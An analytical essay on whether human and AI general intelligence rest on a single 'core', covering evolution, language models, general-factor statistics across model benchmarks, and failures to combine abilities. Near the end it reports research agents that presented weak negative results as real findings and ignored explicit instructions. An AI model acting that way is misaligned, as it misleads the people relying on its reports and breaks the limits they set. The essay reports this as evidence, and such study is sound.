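Our own ancestry is the only clear case of general intelligence appearing where there was none before, and both sides appeal to it. Yudkowsky says chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our impact on the environment. Like Byrnes, he stresses how little evolution separates the two species, so a fairly small addition to an ape's brain must be enough to make it far more general. Evolution shaped our ancestors' brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and people with brains of that kind later built nuclear plants.

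This makes it very unlikely that we evolved separate machinery for each modern subject, since none of our ancestors needed metallurgy or nuclear physics. It is weaker evidence about what the addition was.

Christiano thinks the comparison misleads us about AI. In a passage quoted in the AI researcher Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so it could go a long time without making simple changes that would have made them much better at these things. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so they should find such changes early and progress should be smoother. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because even if AI develops differently from apes, as it may well do, it doesn't follow that it will develop smoothly. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs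 debate* noted that if no simple change would make an ape much better at accumulating culture, then our ancestors did cross a fairly sharp boundary, and Yudkowsky is right by default.

Christiano guesses that the addition was mostly size, meaning more neurons of much the same kind. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours. He argued that if extra brain were enough, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent long ago, because a bigger brain would have needed relatively little of their energy. Ajeya Cotra, the third participant, answered that elephants have fewer synapses (connections between neurons) than we do, and Christiano added that elephants need big brains to operate big bodies. Christiano also pointed to birds, which are clever with very small brains. Brain size has grown at an accelerating rate among both birds and primates, so it seems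 to him that whatever made larger brains worthwhile appeared long before humans. Yudkowsky said he would expect this if intelligence depends on good algorithms, because an animal with better algorithms gains more from each extra neuron.

Cotra then observed that Yudkowsky had given reasons to believe in an important innovation between dinosaurs and humans, but none between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky accepted that his model didn't require the later one in the same way, although he still expected many changes to the brain's algorithms in that period. This concession is important because if the crucial innovation is tens of millions of years old, chimpanzees have it too and can't serve as an example of a mind without it.

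The short time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees can be read either way. Yudkowsky infers that a few changes must have had a large effect, while Christiano infers that there wasn't time for much new design, so most of the difference must come from scaling up what was already there. Christiano also extrapolated from the effect of brain size among living people. He estimated that a human with a chimpanzee-sized brain would fall about four standard deviations below average, or an IQ of 40, which he thought was about right for a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky replied that people with an IQ of 40 may mostly have damaged brains, not scaled-down ones.

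Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, take a position close to Christiano's. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which trace human thought to a single specialised adaptation such as grammar or reading other people's minds. An adaptation for language, for example, is unlikely to explain mathematics as well. They propose that humans can store more information and pass it more quickly between systems such as memory, attention and learning. In one study they cite, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only children aged three and four managed all three. They also argue that such differences of degree can become differences in kind. For example, an animal has to hold four items in memory to notice that ABAB is a repeating pattern, so one that can hold only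 three will never notice it.

If they are right, each side is partly correct. A single broad change would lie behind human generality, as proponents of the threshold argument claim. But the change would come in degrees, and each task would have its own threshold depending on how much information it requires, so a mind with somewhat less capacity than ours could still do a great deal. However, they are arguing for one theory, and they deliberately make no claim about differences within a species, so their paper doesn't support Christiano's extrapolation from human brain sizes. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, describe the whole subject as still "poorly understood".

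Culture could account for a sudden change without any threshold in the brain. Hanson thinks the main human advantage was the ability to accumulate insights and pass them on, thanks to language, free hands and wide travel. He thinks culture gives only minor benefits until it has enough support. The nuclear pile is a good model for this too. The skill of making a better spear dies out if each person who has it teaches 0.99 others on average, but if each teaches 1.01, it survives and later generations can improve it. A slightly better memory or a slightly clearer language could make the difference, without any new way of thinking. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes a similar theory from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who thinks human brilliance comes from people sharing information across communities and generations.

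On this account, we can learn little from the small impact of chimpanzees about what a partial core would yield, because a person who grew up without culture wouldn't build a spaceship either. Still, chimpanzees who live among people don't pick up much of our culture, so our brains must contribute something. Hanson answers that chimpanzees, like most animals, refuse to take our orders, since people have domesticated very few species. That may explain why they don't do simple jobs for us, but it doesn't explain well why none of them learns to read.

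In a conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he had once found the human leap a fairly compelling reason to expect a similar one from AI. After thinking more about it, he came to believe that a sharp cultural shift was part of what caused the human leap, and that no such shift will occur when developers train AI systems. A language model, for instance, starts with a written record of human culture, so the record doesn't have to accumulate first.

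### What the success of language models changes

The success of language models has at least three possible explanations. Generality may have grown by degrees all along, with no threshold to cross. Training on text may already have taken the models across a threshold. Or fluent language may require less general intelligence than people thought, in which case the models could still lack a core.

Progress came in many small steps, which makes sense if there was no threshold. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways rather than a few big ones. The models' breadth fits Hanson's version of this view less well, because one training method produced abilities that he expected engineers to build separately. That breadth is the best reason to think the models have crossed a threshold, but nobody can identify when they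 did.

Benson-Tilsen defends the remaining possibility in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He thinks people are right to conclude from the models' behavior that someone has invented something surprisingly general. But he says they should also conclude that the behavior requires less general intelligence than they had thought, which he calls the "missing update".

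Both conclusions can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before language models existed, you thought it 80% likely that fluent writing requires a core. You gave text prediction a 5% chance of producing a core, which would bring fluency, and a 50% chance of producing fluency if fluency doesn't require a core. Your total probability of getting a fluent model was then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. When a fluent model appears, the probability that it has a core rises from 5% to 0.05/0.14, or about 36%. The probability that fluency requires a core falls from 80% to 0.04/0.14, or about 29%. Someone who forgets the second update will still be at least 80% sure the model has a core. The result depends on the starting numbers. If you had given text prediction a 40% chance of producing a core, you should now be about 95% sure the model has one.

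Engineers built fluent machines before any simple general mind. We would expect the opposite order if a simple core were easier to build than language and language followed from it. This suggests that language is simpler than general intelligence, perhaps because "general intelligence" is only a name for language, reasoning and many other abilities taken together.

But the argument assumes that the models don't have a core, which is the point in dispute. It also assumes that what is easy to build is simple. A language model that adds two numbers uses machinery far more complicated than addition, but that doesn't make addition complicated. With enough text and computing power, engineers may have been able to build complicated models before they understood a simple core of intelligence.

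### Chess, translation and art

Ruthenis's commenter described a pattern in which people think a task requires a core until a machine manages it without one. Chess, translation and art fit this pattern. Deep Blue won at chess by searching enormous numbers of positions, and could do nothing else. Translation software improved through years of small gains. Image generators now produce detailed pictures of almost anything a user describes. Benson-Tilsen finds them about as impressive as language models, and suspects that text impresses people more because they were already used to computers making intricate images.

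Defenders of the threshold can reply that these tasks were narrower than they looked. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that a machine could beat people at chess in an inhuman, specialised way, but that humanlike work in biological research would take a whole mind that could also learn many other jobs. Defenders would also expect the first tasks machines mastered to be ones that don't require a core.

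This reply is reasonable only if its defenders name the difficult tasks in advance, as Yudkowsky did. Otherwise they can claim that any task a machine masters never needed the core. A program that did all of a biologist's research and could learn nothing else would prove Yudkowsky wrong, but a language model that did the same work would not, because it can also translate and write code.

### What each reading predicts

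| Reading | As developers add training and computing power | On tasks far from the training data | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was no threshold | Abilities improve at different times, and the range of tasks widens steadily | Performance declines gradually with distance | Many unrelated abilities appear together after a small change |
| The models have crossed it | Most remaining failures disappear with better memory and tools | Models form new concepts and use them elsewhere | Basic failures persist whatever tools the models have |
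| Language needs less than people thought | Models gain mostly what the data contain | Models fail at new analogies that people manage easily | Models regularly create concepts that the data lack |

Benson-Tilsen makes the most specific prediction. He thinks a language model can combine its concepts in new ways, but can't reshape them to fit a new context as people do. He therefore predicts a limit, well within human ability, beyond which the model fails to recognise or use a new analogy. He expects this to hold even if developers keep training the model the same way after release. If there is no threshold, more training should steadily raise that limit.

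Yudkowsky suggested another test in 2021. He said that if systems like GPT stopped improving and needed a new architecture rather than more layers, this would favour the view that humans differ from their ape ancestors in kind. Christiano thought the bar was silly, because GPT-3 already included small technical changes from GPT-2. Yudkowsky didn't count those changes, but he did count the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He declined to give more examples because he didn't want to help anyone find the next such architecture.

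Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists training on human preferences in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024 as landmarks since the transformer appeared in 2017. Both changed how developers train and use the network more than its design. The models have kept improving without the innovation Yudkowsky had in mind if only a new design counts as one. If new training methods also count, the models needed at least one new idea, which developers found within a few years.

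## What correlated test scores say about a core

Language models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at history and programming too. People's abilities are correlated in a similar way, so psychologists have argued for over a century about whether a single general intelligence is the cause. If one mechanism produced competence in every domain, it would explain the pattern, because systems with a better version of it should do better at everything. But several quite different arrangements would produce the same pattern, and some of them have no core.

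### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if each predicts the other perfectly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of tests as about 0.45 to 0.50.

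Factor analysis summarises such correlations. A close relative, principal component analysis, is easier to follow. It first rescales every test so that its scores have a variance of 1 (variance measures how spread out they are). It then looks for the weighted sum of the scores that differs most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, where r is zero or more, this first component accounts for a share of the total variance equal to

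(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If k tests are unrelated, the first principal component accounts for only 1/k of the variance in scores, no more than a single test would. Its share rises to 100% when the correlation between tests, r, is 1, and one number then sums up all of a person's results. Unlike principal component analysis, factor analysis also separates out what is specific to each test, such as luck or confusing wording. The general factor (g) is what all the tests have in common, and in people it typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

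Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the general factors (g) from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts how people do at school and at work. But he distinguishes psychometric g, a fact about scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes those scores. Only psychological g would be anything like a core.

Researchers have also found general factors in mice, dogs, deer and orangutans, meaning that an animal that does well on one test tends to do well on others. Someone who thinks only humans have a core therefore can't say the core is whatever produces a general factor.

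### The same pattern in language models

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded test results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and narrowed these down to 591 that were reasonably distinct. The 12 tests covered subjects such as school mathematics, American history and health. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, much higher than in people. This is partly because some of the tests had thousands of questions, which reduces the role of luck, and none involved spatial puzzles, which are standard in human test batteries. The average for the six shortest tests was 0.63, still above the human figure.

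Ilić and Gignac declined to call this factor general intelligence. They thought it might instead reflect achievement, the knowledge and skill that the models had picked up in training. Their tests could hardly settle which it was, since two of the three meant to measure fluid reasoning were mathematics tests.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a similar pattern in models that had been through only the first stage of training. They also found that within each family of related models, every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about the same amount to the first component.

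Later studies used newer or larger collections of test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor in data from Artificial Analysis, and treats this partly as a fault of existing tests, many of which seem to measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used by far the largest sample, from a public leaderboard that closed in March 2025. Its tests include spotting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and naming the shape that a piece of code draws.

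| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance on the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of what five factors explained together |

These shares aren't strictly comparable, because the methods differ and a set of similar tests will give a higher figure than a varied one. The samples also include many small models that anyone could download. Of the models whose sizes Ilić and Gignac knew, half had about 7 billion weights or fewer, so their results are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

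### One scale for every model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses the pattern to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). Few models have taken all of them, so Epoch AI works out how hard the benchmarks are from models that have taken more than one. If one model took tests A and B, and another took B and C, then B links A to C. An S-shaped curve then converts a model's position on the scale into an expected score on each benchmark, Epoch AI explains. In its simplest form, the curve is

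expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that distances on such a scale depend on modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ.

The index correlates well with the benchmarks used to build it, which Epoch AI acknowledges is unsurprising. Better evidence for a single dimension is that one number per model reproduces the scores on dozens of different benchmarks quite accurately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for anything this number misses. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and the second is only just distinguishable from chance. Models that rank high on the second component are good at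 carrying out tasks on a computer and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, which explains the title. Epoch AI takes this pattern as slight evidence that abilities are separate, because Anthropic worked hard on coding and did not get exceptional mathematics as a by-product. The evidence is weak because the component might be noise and Epoch AI had to fill in many missing scores from those of similar models.

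Krakauer argues that the general factor has been shrinking. On five tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among seven released in the following six months. He attributes the fall to companies specialising. With seven models in each group, the fall could easily be due to chance. The best models were also approaching full marks on some tests, and when most scores are near the top, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, which lowers the correlations.

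Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which models gain knowledge but lose some coding ability, for example, but the subtraction itself produces most of the negative correlation. Each test had about the same weight in the first component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a positive score on one test has to be offset by negative scores on others. With five tests, the remaining correlations will average about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25 even if no ability trades off against another. The more interesting result is that competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding. This may be a real grouping, although Krakauer's own statistical check could not confirm a second dimension.

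### A general factor with no core behind it

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that a general factor can arise without any general ability. Suppose a person can have up to 1,000 small abilities, such as knowing a particular word or being able to carry a digit. The abilities are equally common and independent, so having one doesn't change the chance of having another. Each test draws on 500 of them at random, and a person's score is how many of those 500 they have.

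Two such tests will have about 250 abilities in common. If each ability contributes a variance of v, the scores on each test have a variance of 500v, of which 250v is shared. The correlation is therefore 250v/500v = 0.5, about what psychologists find in people. With four tests, the first component accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 62.5% of the variance. This mind has no central mechanism, and the general factor is roughly a count of how many of the 1,000 abilities a person has.

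More generally, if each test draws on a share s of the abilities, the correlation between any two tests is s. To get the average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found in language models, each test would have to draw on 73% of the abilities. A large overlap is plausible even for tests as different as algebra and American history, because nearly all the tests require a model to read English, understand the question and answer in the required form.

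Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, is a theory of how abilities develop. They start out unrelated and then help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit L plus a fraction m of the other's level:

x₁ = L₁ + m × x₂ and x₂ = L₂ + m × x₁

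If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the correlation between the final levels is 2m/(1 + m²). A modest m of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.47. Something similar could happen in a language model during training if, for instance, learning to write programs makes it better at following multi-step arguments.

According to Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016), most tests require some of the same general processes, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind, along with skills specific to the test. The general processes act as bottlenecks. Someone whose attention fails on three questions in ten can't score more than about 70% without guessing, however large her vocabulary. This theory comes closest to the idea of a core that organises the other abilities. But it describes several general processes, different tests need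 different ones, and g is a result of the overlap, not its cause.

A single core would also produce positive correlations, so we can't tell from the correlations which of these explanations is right. They also don't rule out a mixture. Most tests might depend on an ability to control attention and also overlap in the thousands of small pieces of knowledge they require.

### Bigger models do better at everything

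Language models' scores also correlate for a reason that psychologists try to exclude when they test people. If you tested six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds together on vocabulary, arithmetic and throwing a ball, the scores would correlate strongly, because sixteen-year-olds are better at all three. That correlation would not show that one mechanism controls both vocabulary and throwing.

A collection of language models is much like this group of children. Developers give some models far more weights, training text and computing power than others, which tends to raise every score. We would expect the straight lines that Ruan and colleagues found if the first component largely tracks these resources. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates correlations between benchmarks when the data cover a long period.

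Statistical corrections remove some of this effect. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement in scores over time, his first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. But a company may release a small model and a large one on the same day, so this correction doesn't remove differences in size and computing power. Kearns corrected for the number of weights, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Two models of the same size can still differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text. A general factor remains after both corrections, but neither study removed all the shared causes, so we can't infer that the remaining factor reflects a shared mechanism.

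Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is mainly a proxy for size. In the standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that five factors accounted for together. In an alternative model that included size and assumed S-shaped curves relating ability to scores, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. However, a third version with S-shaped curves but no term for size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. Changing the curves was enough to split the dominant factor, so its disappearance isn't good evidence that it stood for size. The comparison does show that the number of large factors can depend on how the researcher assumes ability turns into scores.

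### Differences between models and the workings of one

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, whereas a core would be something inside each of them. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, more comfortable seats and quieter engines than cheap ones, so a factor analysis of cars would probably find a strong general factor. That factor would correspond to how much manufacturers spent on each car, not to any single part of it. Test scores can also be highly correlated when every model is jagged, because correlations don't depend on the average score on each test.

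Factor analysis can miss a core as well as suggest one that isn't there. If all 591 models in Ilić and Gignac's sample had exactly the same core, it would not explain why some scored higher than others, so it would add nothing to the correlations. The same is true of people. The argument from human evolution is about something that all humans may have and chimpanzees lack, while g is about differences among humans, so someone could accept everything psychologists have found about g and still take either side in that argument.

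Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators don't need to assume a hidden intelligence. Their definition of generality, like Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, counts only expected performance across a range of tasks. They imagine three engineers designing robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who aims for good average performance succeeds, while the one who looks for a single "athletic intelligence" fails, because the sports make incompatible demands. That incompatibility is built into the example, so the example isn't evidence that real tasks conflict in the same way.

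### Separating a shared cause from a shared mechanism

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for each improvement. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, seemed to fit the contingent world, while the early success of text prediction at many language tasks seemed to fit the deep one better.

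One way to choose between these explanations would be to train many models with the same design, number of weights and computing power, but on different text. Some would get extra chemistry, for example, and others extra legal documents. If the extra chemistry improved only chemistry scores, the general factor in ordinary samples of models would probably come from differences in resources. If it also improved translation and planning, differences in resources could not explain that improvement.

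An experiment that needs less computing is to train one existing model further on a single narrow task and then test it on many others. If the training improved a core, scores should rise even on tasks that share no knowledge or format with the trained one. On Thomson's theory, each task's score should rise in proportion to the number of small abilities it shares with the trained task. On the mutualism theory, much of the benefit might appear only after further training had let the other abilities grow. If the other scores didn't rise, the result would be harder to interpret, because narrow training might add a skill without affecting a core that the model already had.

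Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. This is a rough clue that they don't expect general improvement alone to produce specialised skills. But the spending doesn't show how much the training improves other skills, and a developer might pay for it even if it improved many of them.

Epoch AI also suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark they haven't seen, to check whether their scores follow the general dimension. But it is hard to know what the models saw in training. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known ones may give a misleading picture.

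Researchers can also disable parts of a single model and see which abilities fail together, which would at least be evidence about the inside of one system. But disabling whatever lets a model read English would ruin its scores on almost every test, even though reading English isn't general intelligence.

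## Strong abilities that fail to work together

If the core is whatever organises a system's other abilities, a language model without one could pass a test of each ability and still fail at jobs that need several at once. Correlations between test scores can't reveal this failure, because models take each test separately. To find it, testers have to measure two abilities one at a time and then set tasks that require both.

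### A test for integration

Suppose a model translates Spanish invoices correctly 90% of the time and works out the tax on English invoices correctly 90% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, it should work out the tax on Spanish invoices correctly 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. If it scores only 50%, something is going wrong beyond the mistakes it makes on each part.

This conclusion doesn't depend much on whether the two kinds of mistake are independent. If each kind affects 10% of the invoices, 80% are correct when the mistakes never fall on the same invoice, and 90% when they always do. In general, for success rates a and b, the combined rate should lie between a + b − 1 and the smaller of a and b.

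| Translation alone | Tax alone | Expected on both | Actual score | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80 to 90% | 82% | None |
| 90% | 90% | 80 to 90% | 50% | Combining the two |
| 90% | 55% | 45 to 55% | 50% | A weak component (tax) |

The test is fair only if each part is as hard in the combined task as it was alone. The tax calculation might be harder for Spanish invoices, for example, if they involve unfamiliar tax rules. Testers can check this by giving the model a correct English translation of each Spanish invoice and asking only for the tax. They can also tell the model to translate first and then calculate. If that instruction raises the score from 50% to 81%, the model could already do both steps but didn't organise them without being told.

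A single wrong answer proves much less. A model might recommend walking when you ask whether to walk or drive to a garage 100 metres away that is going to repair your car. It probably has the information that a garage can't repair a car that isn't there, but you would have to check that with a separate question before calling the mistake a failure to combine.

### Two facts at a time

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Ofir Press and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could combine facts it could recall separately. They asked where a celebrity was born, then asked for a fact about that place, such as its telephone calling code. They also combined both steps into one question, without naming the place. The compositionality gap is the share of two-step questions that the model gets wrong, counting only those for which it gets both separate steps right.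 GPT-3's gap was about 40%, and was similar in small and large versions of the model, although the large ones answered more of the single-fact questions correctly.

The gap shrank when Press and colleagues had the model write out and answer follow-up questions before giving its final answer. GPT-3 could often combine two facts once the first was written down. Balesni, Korbak and Evans later tested this more cleanly in *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024) by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts that appeared in separate documents. The models could combine these facts if they wrote out their steps, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

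Leading models now usually write out a chain of thought, so this gap matters less in practice than it did in 2022. It also doesn't clearly separate models from people. Someone working out the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace presumably takes an intermediate step too, by thinking of Mexico first, even without writing it down.

### Explaining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of gap, between defining a concept and applying it. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to classify, write and edit examples of them. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. Where a model had given a correct definition, its "potemkin rate", a measure of failure to apply the concept, averaged 55% for classifying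 examples and 40% for both writing and editing them.

The 55% is twice the models' actual error rate. Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 100% mean pure guessing. The models got roughly 28 questions in 100 wrong, which is still a lot for something they had just defined correctly.

We can examine students by asking for definitions because a student who defines a concept well can usually apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that such exams are informative about a model only if it misunderstands things in the ways people do. Their results are good evidence that the models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, misunderstood things in different ways than people do.

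Most of these failures look like weakness in a single ability, since classifying examples can be tested by itself. One example looks more like a failure to combine abilities. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme. It could write the line and check the rhyme, but it didn't use the check while writing.

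### Errors in long work

Checking matters more as jobs get longer. If a model completes each step with probability p and can't undo a mistake, it completes n steps with probability p^n. If p is 95%, a 20-step job succeeds 0.95^20 = 36% of the time. If the model catches and repairs four errors in five, only one step in a hundred stays wrong, and the job succeeds 0.99^20 = 82% of the time. Halving the number of mistakes without repairing any would raise the success rate only to 0.975^20 = 60%.

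METR's 50% time horizon measures the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long a skilled person would take. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, this was about 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

A model's 80% horizon, the job length at which it succeeds four times in five, is much shorter than its 50% horizon. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a job, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32, and the 80% horizon for Mythos would be about five hours. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) found from METR's data that the ratio has averaged 0.19 since GPT-4, which would give Mythos an 80% horizon of about three hours.

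A lower ratio means worse results on short jobs for a given 50% horizon, but better results on long ones, because success falls off more slowly. Mineault and colleagues describe this with a curve that is equivalent to

S(t) = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

S(t) is the chance of completing a job of length t, H is the 50% horizon (the job length at which that chance is 50%), and k sets the curve's shape. A constant risk of failure gives k = 1. The estimates of k are about 0.68 for recent models and 0.36 for people. For jobs four times as long as H, the formula gives a success rate of 6% with constant risk, 17% for the models and 32% for people.

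Mineault and colleagues think people's curve is flatter partly because of metacognition, monitoring one's own work and changing course when it goes badly. They also note that the 50% horizon grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Mythos while the shape of the curve stayed the same. They infer that models have improved by making fewer errors at each step, without changing how they carry out long tasks.

I doubt that the curves can show this. In the 20-step example, repairing four errors in five had the same effect as cutting the error rate from 5% to 1%. Better repair can therefore lengthen the horizon without changing the curve's shape. A group whose members never repair errors can also produce a flat curve. If half the people know a subject well and half barely know it, the weaker half soon start failing as tasks get longer. The group's success rate then falls slowly because only the experts still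 succeed.

The comparison with people also concerns how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer, not how high they are. In METR's data, people completed only about half of the 90-minute tasks and 20% of the 16-hour tasks, while Mythos completed about 50% of the 16-hour tasks. If both rates kept falling along the same curves, people would overtake Mythos only on tasks longer than 200 hours, where both would nearly always fail.

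### Noticing a fault and acting on it

Mineault and colleagues have more direct evidence from a small programming test. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all from late 2025, ten times each to build a web app for practising three chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, but none could reliably complete the task, most often because they supplied invalid positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check, which the rules don't allow.

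A novice programmer might struggle to make the pieces move, but would try out the puzzles. Mineault and colleagues also gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, repeated feedback, but it kept proposing positions the same way and never checked them with the chess software it had already loaded. Since the model could also write code, this looks like a failure to combine abilities. The researchers accept that newer models may well pass this test.

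Some researchers call the abilities that language models lack "cognitive dark matter". Their list includes metacognition, flexibility, lifelong learning, finding new explanations, social and common sense, and emotional intelligence. They argue that models lack these abilities because the training data is mostly what people have written, and people rarely write down the thinking behind it, such as the moment when someone realises that a plan isn't working. They propose training models on recordings of eye movements, brain activity and people thinking aloud, and collecting about 500 hours of this data as a first milestone. If their explanation is right, models need different data more than a new core, but the researchers haven't yet shown that such data would help.

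*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer work. It took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent (a model with a harness that lets it work on a computer by itself) was given six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics cards and web access. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers who wrote each paper then reviewed the agent's attempt as if it were a conference submission.

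The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half the money unspent. They also ignored clear instructions, including a limit on the paper's length.

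The agents had other AI tools review their drafts throughout. In dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. Yet the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing with the same approach. They could run new experiments, but they didn't use the criticism to decide which ones to run.

This may still be a missing component, because designing a better experiment is a distinct ability that nobody had measured separately. A researcher could test this by reading each critical review and telling the agent in a sentence what to try next. If the agent then produced a good paper, its engineering and writing would be sound, and it would lack only the ability to choose what to try next.

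Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. When the team repeated one trial with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. It's less clear how human researchers would compare, because most of their NeurIPS submissions are also rejected, and the original authors had months to work on their questions. The fair comparison would be with an able researcher who had six days.

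More recent models do better but still have some of the same faults. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to find an open question in his own field, entrepreneurship, and write a paper on it. The model estimated that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its registration fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but not publishable. It was 182 pages long because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

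Mollick also asked the model to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem in minutes but had not noticed any of them. Mollick admits that he can't always tell whether the model lacked taste or he had failed to say what he wanted.

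Mollick counts an AI as AGI if it can match most human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on computers. He concludes that Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition and calls it "Jagged AGI". He had used the same phrase in April 2025 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mollick says the gaps in AI ability are no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe.

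Mollick's trials are one person's impressions, without fixed scoring or a human comparison group. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary on *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found them convincing, but he had to trust Mollick's account because he couldn't afford to test the model properly.

### People are uneven too

In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solve difficult mathematical problems but fail at very easy ones. One of his examples was a model that answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger.

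People are uneven too, but Ruthenis argues in *A Bear Case* (2025) that their abilities vary mostly between domains. A brilliant surgeon may be hopeless with money, though a surgeon who can do one operation can usually do a very similar one. Ruthenis says that models can be superb at one task and bad at another in the same domain, even when any person who could do the first could do the second. He concludes that a model is competent only at the scattered problems whose solutions are in its training data and at problems very similar to them.

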